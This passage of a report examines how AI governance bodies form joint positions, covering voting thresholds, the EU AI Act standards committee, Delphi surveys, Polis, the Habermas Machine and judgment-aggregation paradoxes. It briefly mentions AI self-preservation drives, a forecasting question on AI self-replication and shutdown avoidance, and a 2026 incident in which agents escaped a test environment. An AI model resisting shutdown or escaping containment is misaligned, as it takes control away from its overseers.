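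Letting the chair decide alone is fastest because there is no voting period. A draft that goes once through each ISO/IEC stage spends at least 26 weeks out for comment and votes, and CEN's enquiry and formal vote take 20 weeks. Neither figure includes the time needed to rewrite the text in between. Rough consensus has no fixed timetable. A simple question may take an afternoon, but one serious objection can hold up a text until somebody finds an answer.

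The rules also give blocking power to different people. If all 30 members in the example voted, any eight could stop a text under the ISO/IEC rule, whatever their size. CEN's rule lets a few populous countries do so. Under rough consensus, only an unanswered technical objection can block the text, even if just one person raises it. When the chair has the final decision, members cannot block the text within the procedure, however many object, but they can refuse to put their names to it.

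This last possibility limits how far any rule can override a minority. A member who loses a vote in CEN still has to adopt the standard, and leaving the organisation would mean losing influence over every other standard, but a company that loses an argument over a voluntary pledge can refuse to sign. A body writing a pledge therefore needs nearly all the companies that have to carry it out to agree, even if its rules require only a majority. It needs less agreement from members who only comment on the text. A body writing a scientific assessment can override objections more freely, because its findings can be useful without a company's cooperation.

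Low thresholds have a further cost. A member who expects to be outvoted has little reason to reveal what compromise would be acceptable, and the majority has little reason to ask. Resnick thinks that voting makes people dig in sooner. High thresholds tempt members to hold out for concessions on matters that have nothing to do with their objection. The ISO/IEC requirement for technical reasons is a partial remedy, because a national body has to state a problem that others can examine. It can still make up a technical reason for a political vote. (Voting on connected clauses one at a time can also produce a contradictory text, whatever the threshold.)

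### A two-thirds rule for the UN panel

Before the UN created its scientific panel on AI, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a decision rule for it. This Oxford plan would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the expert committee. The experts would have agreed on the annual report by consensus, with a norm of including every credible position, and a council of 40 governments would then have reviewed it.

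The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to amend it, and any government could add a dissenting footnote. If the council could not reach consensus on the whole report, it would approve it by a two-thirds vote. If all 40 governments voted, 27 would have to agree to change a sentence, so 14 could protect the experts' wording, but the same 14 could also block the report.

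The climate panel's governments decide by consensus. Morse and colleagues chose a two-thirds rule instead because the AI panel would report every year, on a wider range of subjects, and they wanted political intervention only on matters of broad concern. The later American vote against the panel's membership suggests that they were right to worry about a veto. If the United States had sat on such a council and objected to a finding, a consensus rule would have let it hold up the report. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have needed 13 allies to do so, and without them it could only have had its objection recorded in a footnote.

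The General Assembly adopted neither the council nor its voting rule. The Oxford plan would have given the report more political weight, but two-thirds of the council could have voted to soften an accurate sentence. The footnotes would not have fully solved this problem, because the plan lets governments and advisory councils add them, not the scientists who would have been outvoted.

### The committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act

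CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) has worked on AI standards since 2021. The European Files reports that in May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The standards were meant to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. Each country has one delegation on the committee. The national bodies appoint experts, who write the drafts in working groups and serve there in a personal capacity. Other organisations can take part as observers, without a vote.

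A timeline from the Council of the EU shows an original deadline of April 2025. The Commission later moved it to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to take effect. By autumn 2025 the committee was on course to miss that date too.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the two organisations' technical boards approved in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could make final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, the committee would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

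The usual rules also let a committee skip the formal vote, but only if it has accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. The October measures postpone the changes instead. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* advises members with technical comments to vote "yes" only if they could accept the draft without the changes they propose. A national body that finds a serious flaw in an otherwise useful draft must therefore vote against the whole draft or accept the flaw until the next version. Choosing people who are already active for the small drafting group saves time, but it favours organisations that can pay staff to be active.

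CEN-CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The enquiry is still a safeguard, since the votes have to meet the normal threshold, but it is weaker than the usual procedure because commenters cannot expect to see their changes in the published text. Skipping the formal vote saves only eight weeks, so most of the time gained would have to come from faster drafting and postponing revisions.

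The first standard to appear, EN 18286, did not use the shortcut. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI should run a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records they use to control how they develop and maintain their AI. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July, 15 months after the original deadline.

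By then the EU had changed the law through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that began to apply on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the delay was meant to leave time for the necessary standards and support measures. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* adds that several countries were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies that would enforce the rules, so JTC 21 was only part of the reason.

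The postponement shows why a body should settle in advance what happens if it cannot agree. Companies that did not want the high-risk duties gained 12 to 16 months from the delay, whether or not any of them tried to cause it. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or inadequate standards. Kerry warned in 2024 against using that power freely, arguing that standards bodies are generally better informed and more agile than governments. JTC 21's slow progress does not support his claim about agility. A credible threat to use common specifications might have given JTC 21's members more reason to compromise.

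The Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026. The citation creates a presumption of compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to receive this presumption. A factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development, but the published ones include purely informative reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The draft on risk management, which matters more directly for safety, went out for enquiry only in May 2026.

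### The charge of industry dominance

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses technology companies of writing the rules for their own products in private. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of these 78 worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society representatives made up 9% of the members.

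The 55% figure includes consultancies, which may work for public bodies as well as for industry. Companies alone make up 38%, which is still about four times the share of civil society, and the difference is unlikely to be an accident. Kerry, who defends industry-led standards, accepts that most campaign groups, universities and small firms lack the skills or resources to participate actively. He suggests creating intermediary bodies to represent them.

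In its defence, CEN-CENELEC points out that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, and that a special task group helps under-represented groups take part. Also in its favour, national bodies rather than the people in this count adopt the standards by weighted vote, so four Microsoft employees in a working group do not have four votes on the final text. CEN tells each national body to reflect the balance of opinion among industry, authorities and civil society in its country.

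They can still greatly influence what the national bodies vote on. A vote can accept or reject a draft but rarely improves it, and under the October measures even accepted criticisms may have to wait for the next version. The national committees that decide how a country votes may also have trouble finding campaigners with the time to attend. The counts are good evidence that industry has an advantage in drafting. To show that industry controls the outcome, a critic would need to trace clauses to particular companies and show that other members had objected.

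Outsiders cannot do this, because JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or its list of participants. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of a mandatory code of conduct. It also gave data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping the minutes private, according to an inquiry document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Neither reason seems to prevent JTC 21 from publishing a list of participating organisations, or a short account of the main objections and how the committee answered them.

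In a letter during the inquiry, the European Ombudsman acknowledged efforts to make the process more inclusive but called the lack of public access significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. She asked the Commission to act on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), after the first standard had already taken legal effect.

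## Finding out where members agree before drafting

Members of JTC 21 learn much of what the others think by commenting on a draft. By then someone has settled the structure and given a first answer to every question, so anyone who disagrees has to ask for a change. A convener can learn the same things earlier by asking each member the same questions privately before drafting starts.

In a meeting, the first speakers influence the rest. A junior researcher may not want to contradict a famous one, and a company's employee may be reluctant to agree aloud with a campaigner. People also tend to defend whatever they have said in front of others. If five members give the same answer in a meeting, four may have followed the first, which can't happen when members answer privately.

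Privacy has drawbacks too. A representative may privately accept something that her organisation later refuses to sign, so it helps to ask which answers the organisation has cleared. Members who expect the results to guide the drafting may exaggerate their positions. If the body includes only one chip maker, deleting its name will not hide which answers came from it.

The questions should use plain words. Most of the AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Yet 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop drives to preserve themselves. A question that relied on the term would mainly have tested whether they knew it. The survey also found more common ground than public arguments suggest, with 77%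 agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks and only 17% agreeing that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, turns private questioning into a procedure:

1. The organisers write the questions and try them out on a few people.
2. Each panellist answers alone, with a rating or a probability and the reasons for it.
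3. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons.
4. The panellists answer again, and may change their answers or keep them.
5. The organisers repeat the third and fourth steps until a stopping rule applies.

*Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), which used the method on a software question, lists three possible stopping rules: stop when the panel reaches consensus, when the answers stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds. Stopping only at consensus is risky because the organisers may keep going until the dissenters get tired. The other two rules let a panel finish while members still disagree.

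*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Panellists gave detailed ratings only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings, the comments explaining those ratings, and summaries.

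The panel rated on a five-point scale how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. An item reached consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The paper's supplement gives the second figure as 50%, which could change the result for borderline items.) The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

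Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be right, but the threshold exaggerates the difference in agreement in one respect. If an item's median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the panel must have answered 5, so the item is already close to meeting the second condition. An item with a median of 3 has no such advantage. The first condition has the opposite effect, because answers can differ from a median of 5 in only one direction. A body that sets such a threshold should check how it treats the middle of the scale before drawing strong conclusions from the items that fail.

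The panel did not agree on priorities either. Only 26.8% of the experts put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among the three risks that worried them most. Their answers on the welfare of AI systems were so hard to interpret that the researchers left them out of the main charts. The scale for harm did not count harm to AI systems, and panellists dealt with this in different ways.

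Each expert rated the severity of each risk by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers set no threshold for these ratings. On average, the panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Two experts who both answered 20% may therefore have imagined very different events, and a joint position that quoted the average would be ambiguous in the same way.

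This panel is also a poor guide to what a multi-stakeholder body would accept. Only 4% of the experts who gave their type of employer worked for frontier AI companies, and 5% worked for governments. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a variant called a policy Delphi, which is designed to bring out disagreement. In mid-2024, 29 European AI experts rated statements about AI governance over two rounds, giving separate scores for qualities such as desirability and feasibility. Separate scores are worth collecting because a single score for "support" can hide disagreement. For example, a campaigner and a regulator may both want a licensing law, although the regulator doubts that anyone could enforce it.

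Even so, a score doesn't show the conditions members attach to their support. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that a numerical definition of consensus can suppress dissent or misrepresent partial agreement. Someone who wants audits only for the largest developers may give the same 4 out of 5 as someone who wants them for all developers. The difference appears only in the comments, so the drafter should read those as well as the charts.

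### Opinion mapping with Polis

Polis, an open-source online tool, lets participants write the statements they vote on, whereas in a Delphi study the organisers write the questions. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements but cannot reply to them, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software uses only the votes to place people who vote alike close together on a map and divide the map into groups, so a company lawyer and a campaigner may end up in the same group. It then looks for statements that every group supports.

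In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used the Polis software to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The software found two groups of respondents, but they agreed on most statements.

To see why support across groups can matter more than the total, suppose that 100 people vote on two statements and that the software sorts them into a group of 60 and a group of 40:

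| Statement | Group A (60 people) | Group B (40 people) | Overall support | Support in the least supportive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should pay for all outside audits | 54 agree (90%) | 6 agree (15%) | 60% | 15% |
| An outside auditor should see test results before release | 31 agree (52%) | 24 agree (60%) | 55% | 52% |

The first statement has more support overall, but only 15% of group B agrees with it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes max-min agreement, which ranks statements by their support in the least supportive group. By this measure, the second statement ranks higher, with 52% against 15%. Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, with a small correction for low numbers of votes. Without the correction, the second statement scores 0.52 × 0.60, or about 0.31, and the first scores 0.90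 × 0.15, or about 0.14.

Neither statement has enough support to pass an ISO/IEC ballot. The drafter can use the ranking only to choose which one to work on. The ranking also favours vague statements such as "AI should be safe", which every group will support. If fifty employees organise to vote the same way, they may show up on the map as a separate group, and every statement then needs their support. Fixing the groups in advance, for example by type of organisation, prevents this, but the convener then has to decide which divisions matter.

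### The Habermas Machine

Someone still has to turn shared views into a text. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do this. Their Google DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

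The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One model drafted many group statements from these opinions, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used the predictions to hold a simulated election. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner in private, and ranked revised versions.

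The researchers also made one person in each of 75 groups a mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, which is a modest margin over mediators who were not professionals. Outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

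The change in participants' own opinions is more relevant to a body seeking a joint position. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. This difference rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share entirely on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose participants only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together.

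The wording reflected minority views fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and according to a computer analysis of the text, their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. But when people changed sides, the majority gained more often than the minority did.

Critics object to the aim of the system more than to its results. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the goal of discussion. Palomo Hernández examines the norms and values its designers built into the system. The Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

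Volpe's objection matters in practice for AI safety, since a model that maximizes approval may produce wording that members approve because each reads it differently. The experiments measured whether people endorsed a statement, not whether they would apply it to a case in the same way, which is the second test of coherence. The system also does not check facts, so it could turn a shared mistake about a model's abilities into a well-written statement.

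### Trials since then

The participants in the British experiments did not speak for organisations, and nobody had to carry out what they endorsed. The peacebuilding project that Konya and colleagues describe came closer to the conditions of a multi-stakeholder body. From April to July 2024, they worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders and the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups.

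The organisers first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel, and then held a joint one. In each dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. The organisers picked out answers with support across groups and used a language model to condense them while keeping the participants' own phrases. Human experts checked the results before the participants voted on them. At least 84% of participants on every side supported the final statements, which included demands to world leaders.

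Konya and colleagues call this a case study, and it had no comparison group. The participants already worked for peace, and they voted as individuals, so their votes did not commit their organisations to anything. But the separate first dialogues are worth copying, because they let members work out what they think before they have to respond to the other side. Ranking by the least supportive group also kept the largest delegation from simply outvoting the others.

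Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, found less encouraging results in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In two studies with 879 people, groups of three had five minutes to discuss online how to divide money between charities. Their decisions affected $7,200 in real donations. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one, mostly saying that it made the discussion more inclusive, although measured participation did not improve. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points.

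These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The Habermas Machine gave people time to write in private, offered them several statements and let them criticise the winner, whereas the facilitators joined a short live chat. The private writing and the critiques may matter more than the use of AI. Parisi and colleagues also show that a convener cannot judge a facilitator by members' satisfaction, because members may like a process that has shifted their decision without their noticing. Comparing the decision with the private answers each member gave before the meeting would at least show whether it had shifted.

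*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which telling people about AI's role made certain groups significantly less willing to join a deliberation. A body that needs sceptical campaigners to take part should ask them before it adopts an AI tool.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take so much time. Organisations with few staff would gain most if this worked. But *DOCKET* (2026), which compares AI-written claims about proposed US regulations with real public comments, suggests they might also be the worst represented. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, every model agreed with labour groups less often than with industry. The models worked from simple prompts, so better instructions might help. For now, a convener who cannot reach a trade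 union should not let a model answer for it.

### Worried and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to learn why informed people disagree so much about catastrophe. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute investigate it together. This one followed a 2022 forecasting tournament, after which experts and generalist forecasters still disagreed widely about AI.

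In April and May 2023, 22 people read background material, made forecasts and discussed them online. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about many subjects. From the start to the end of the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute any change in their views to the discussion.

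The group also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive but would take a real demonstration seriously. The worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. The researchers calculated that the expected effect of learning the answer was to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

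Even this crux needed careful wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the crux referred to a system that restarts its own copies when one goes down, or one that can break into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people could agree to change their minds if AI "replicates itself" and later disagree about whether that had happened.

The two sides were much closer on a broader question. When asked how likely extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being was within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried participants 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result. It suggests that the sceptics don't think AI is harmless, and that part of the disagreement is about how soon and how completely things might go wrong.

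You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the tournament found that both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This is a reason to trust them less on the speed of progress, but it does not settle how dangerous the resulting systems are.

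The institute has since run larger panels. In July 2025 it published forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a test showed that a model already had.

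Conditional questions like this suit a joint position. The experts were badly wrong about when the capability would arrive, but their answers about what to do if it arrived were still usable. Similarly, members who disagree about dates can agree on a measure that takes effect when a model passes a named test.

In November 2025 the institute began to publish results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. The median expert expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, but much faster progress than the public did. Expectations did not differ systematically by profession. A convener therefore has to ask an economist or an industry researcher what they expect, rather than infer it from their job title.

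### When discussion narrows a gap

The groups that used the Habermas Machine moved closer together after about an hour, while the forecasters barely moved in two months. One likely reason is how firmly people held their views. Many of the British participants were probably thinking hard about their question for the first time. When a representative sample discussed Brexit, on which most people had already taken sides, the researchers saw no change. Members of an AI safety body have often defended their positions for years, so they are more like the forecasters.

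What discussion can achieve also depends on the kind of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes over who is exposed to a risk as largely factual, and disputes over who is responsible for it as largely about values. Discussion can narrow a factual dispute only if someone present has the missing information, and nobody has it for a catastrophe that has never happened. In that case, and in disputes about values, members can still find out exactly what they disagree about and what would change their minds.

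The British experiments also raise a doubt about the Delphi method, which relies heavily on showing panellists one another's opinions. The groups in those experiments moved closer together when they judged and criticised a proposed common statement, but not when they read one another's opinions. Delphi panels have more rounds and usually more expertise, so the result may not apply to them. But a convener who has circulated everyone's views twice without bringing them closer should probably try out a short common statement before asking for a third round of ratings.

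When answers converge, the convener should find out why, because panellists who see that they are far from the median may move toward it just to avoid standing out. The convener can ask everyone who changed an answer to name the argument that persuaded them, which helps to distinguish learning from conformity. If nobody can name one, the original spread of answers is the better guide to what members will defend later.

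A disagreement can still be useful to the drafter when discussion has explained it but not narrowed it. The worried and sceptical forecasters disagreed by a factor of more than 150 about the chance of catastrophe by 2100, but both groups thought it mattered whether AI could copy itself and resist shutdown. They could have jointly asked for independent tests of that ability, much as researchers in the Singapore Consensus of 2025 agreed on a list of safety problems to study. They had also said in advance what would change their minds, so a convener could ask them whether their views had changed after an incident like the one at OpenAI in 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environment.

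## Combining separate judgments into one position

Once a convener knows what each member thinks, the obvious way to combine their answers into one position is to vote on each question and write down what the majority accepts. If the questions are logically linked, the resulting text can contradict itself even if each member's answers are consistent.

Suppose a body has three equal blocs and must advise on a new model. Its members disagree about two facts:

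- P: the model gives attackers serious help.
- Q: attackers can bypass the model's safeguards.

Blocs A, B and C all agree that the developer should delay release if and only if P and Q are both true. A accepts both, B accepts only P, and C accepts only Q.

| | P: serious help? | Q: safeguards fail? | Delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
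| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority results break the rule even though each bloc follows it. A and B form the majority for P, and A and C form the majority for Q, but only A, a minority, accepts both. A text built from the three votes would say that both dangers exist and that together they require a delay, but it would then advise against a delay.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts, where a majority of judges may hold that a contract was valid and a majority that the defendant broke it, even though most do not find the defendant liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* credits Poisson with first noticing a similar problem in 1837.

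Members may not notice the contradiction, because each bloc agrees with two of the three majority judgments. The majority judgments also fit the members' views more closely than any consistent set of answers would. They produce three differences in total across the three blocs, while any consistent set would produce at least four.

### List and Pettit's theorem

A cleverer way of counting might seem to be the solution. But List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no method can satisfy all of these conditions when the questions include two independent claims and whether both are true:

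- **Universal domain.** The method works for any combination of members' views, as long as each member has answered every question consistently.
- **Anonymity.** It matters how many members accept a judgment, but not which members they are.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to a question depends only on the votes on that question, and the same standard applies to every question.
- **Collective rationality.** The group answers every question, does not contradict itself, and accepts whatever follows from its other answers.

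The three blocs show why. Two of them accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat these three judgments alike, since they have equal support. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both" and must accept that both are true, which contradicts its refusal to accept P.

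The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a two-thirds rule or any other threshold. No method that meets the other conditions can guarantee against contradictions, though not every vote on linked questions will produce one. A body that wants that guarantee has to give up one of those conditions.

### What each way out gives up

The members can vote on the premises, P and Q, and use the rule to derive the conclusion. In the example they would recommend delay, although two of the three blocs oppose it. This gives up systematicity, because nobody counts the votes on the conclusion. In return the body can explain its decision, which matters if it has to answer to a court or the public.

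Voting on premises can overrule the whole group, not just a majority. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so voting on premises would commit them to making it.

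Voting on premises also gives members a reason to misreport their beliefs. If bloc B expects a delay that it opposes, it can vote against P even though it believes P. P then fails, which prevents the delay, and the body publishes a finding that two of the three blocs think is false.

If the members vote only on the conclusion, they recommend no delay. The decision follows the majority's wishes, but the body has no agreed reason for it. Bloc B would say that the safeguards hold, and bloc C would say that the model isn't much use to attackers. Voting this way may be acceptable for a pledge, where companies mainly need to know what they have promised. It would be a poor basis for a scientific assessment, because readers want the findings.

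Choosing between these two methods assumes that everyone agrees on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that members may disagree, since one person's conclusion can be another's premise. A member who is certain that the release is harmless may reason backwards that P or Q must be false.

The order of voting can have the same effect. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies bodies that take linked questions one at a time and let earlier answers bind later ones. If the three blocs vote on P and then on Q, they get a delay. If they vote first on delay and then on P, they reject the delay and accept P. Their decision about what to do then settles a question of fact, because they must infer that the safeguards work, although two blocs believe the opposite. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the result. Dietrich and List prove that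 a procedure with this weakness generally also rewards insincere voting.

A third method looks for the consistent set of answers nearest to the members' own. For each possible set, someone counts how many answers each bloc would have to change and adds up the changes:

| Candidate position | Changes for A | Changes for B | Changes for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, delay | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
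| P, not Q, no delay | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not P, Q, no delay | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Not P, not Q, no delay | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three positions tie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the equivalent court case, so the body needs some other way to choose between them. If the three blocs were unequal in size, the largest would get its whole position, provided P and Q each still had a majority. The result also depends on how much each answer counts. Counting the answers on P and Q double leads to a recommendation to delay, while counting the answer on delay double leads to a recommendation against it. A body that uses this method should fix the weights before anyone knows the votes.

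The members can also let a drafter repair the text. This gives up anonymity, because one person's judgment counts for more than the others'. List and Pettit suggest limiting the drafter's power to cases where the votes conflict and allowing an appeal. Unlike any counting method, a drafter can rewrite the question. All three blocs accept the rule, so a drafter might propose that an outside evaluator test for P and Q and that the developer delay release if both tests are positive. But if the drafter instead picks one of the tied positions without saying so, members may mistake the drafter's choice for the result of the vote.

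Finally, discussion may remove the conflict before the vote. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer "yes" are all on one side of those who answer "no". The member in the middle then agrees with every majority, so the majority positions are as consistent as that member's own answers. This would happen if everyone who doubted the safeguards also thought the model was dangerous. It is less likely when the questions call for different expertise. Biologists might worry about P and security engineers about Q, and each group might trust that the other problem is under control.

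### Why two-thirds is not quite enough

The body can also avoid contradicting itself by accepting a judgment only if a supermajority supports it. In the example, the judgments P, Q and "no delay" clash. Requiring support from strictly more than two-thirds of members guarantees that the body will never accept all three.

If more than two-thirds of the members accept each of the three judgments, fewer than one-third reject each one. Those who reject at least one therefore make up less than the whole group, so at least one member must accept all three. No consistent member can do this, because the three judgments are inconsistent together.

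A body would avoid publishing the contradiction if it required more than two-thirds support for each clause. Exactly two-thirds is not enough because two of the three blocs support each judgment, and each bloc rejects a different one. All three judgments would therefore pass under a threshold of "at least two-thirds".

The supermajority needed to guarantee a consistent joint position rises with the number of judgments that can clash. *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List, 2006) shows that the threshold must be above (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest set of judgments that contradict one another together but would be consistent if any one were removed. If that set has ten judgments, the threshold must be above 90%. Adding unrelated clauses does not raise it.

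The example treats the rule about delay as settled. Suppose a fourth bloc of equal size accepts P and Q but rejects the rule and opposes delay, because a less careful competitor would release its own model first. P, Q, the rule and "no delay" now each have 75% support, but a body cannot consistently accept all four. The principles that connect a body's findings to its recommendations are easy to miss, but the body should count them too, because members may disagree about them.

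A high threshold can leave the body unable to reach a position. With the original three blocs and a threshold above two-thirds, the body could adopt its rule, which has unanimous support, but could not answer whether P or Q is true or whether to delay. That outcome may accurately reflect the blocs' disagreement, but it gives little help to a developer with a release date.

Taking no position can also mislead readers. A 100-member body might have 40 members in bloc A and 30 each in B and C, and accept any statement with at least 70% support. Findings P and Q both pass with exactly 70%. Delay has only 40% support and "no delay" has 60%, so the text takes no position on release. But anyone who reads the two findings alongside the rule linking them to delay will conclude that the body wants a delay, which most of its members oppose. Dietrich and List prove that, when three or more judgments can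 clash, a uniform threshold is guaranteed to accept everything that follows from the accepted text only if it requires unanimity.

### When this happens in real bodies

The theorem applies most directly to a body that votes on linked clauses separately and keeps every result. Many bodies settle the clauses separately and then vote on the whole text, as national bodies do in an ISO/IEC ballot. The final vote lets members catch a contradiction, but they may still let it through because each bloc has won two of its three points and could lose another if a clause is reopened.

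The danger is greatest when separate working groups write the findings and the recommendations, because each group can follow its own majority without seeing the conflict between them. The same problem can arise when decisions are made at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. An AI safety body might define "serious help" one year and decide the next year, with different members present, what developers must do about it. The danger is much smaller if the clauses are unrelated, or if one person proposes a complete text that the others accept or reject as a whole.

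Conveners can easily detect the problem if they keep each member's answers together instead of recording only the totals for each clause. If two-thirds of members accept P and two-thirds accept Q, the share who accept both could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds, so conveners cannot tell from the totals alone whether most members want a delay.

### Combining probabilities

Members can avoid some of these conflicts by giving probabilities, as panellists in expert surveys do, but then the body has to choose how to combine them. If one member puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 25%, the arithmetic mean is 13%.

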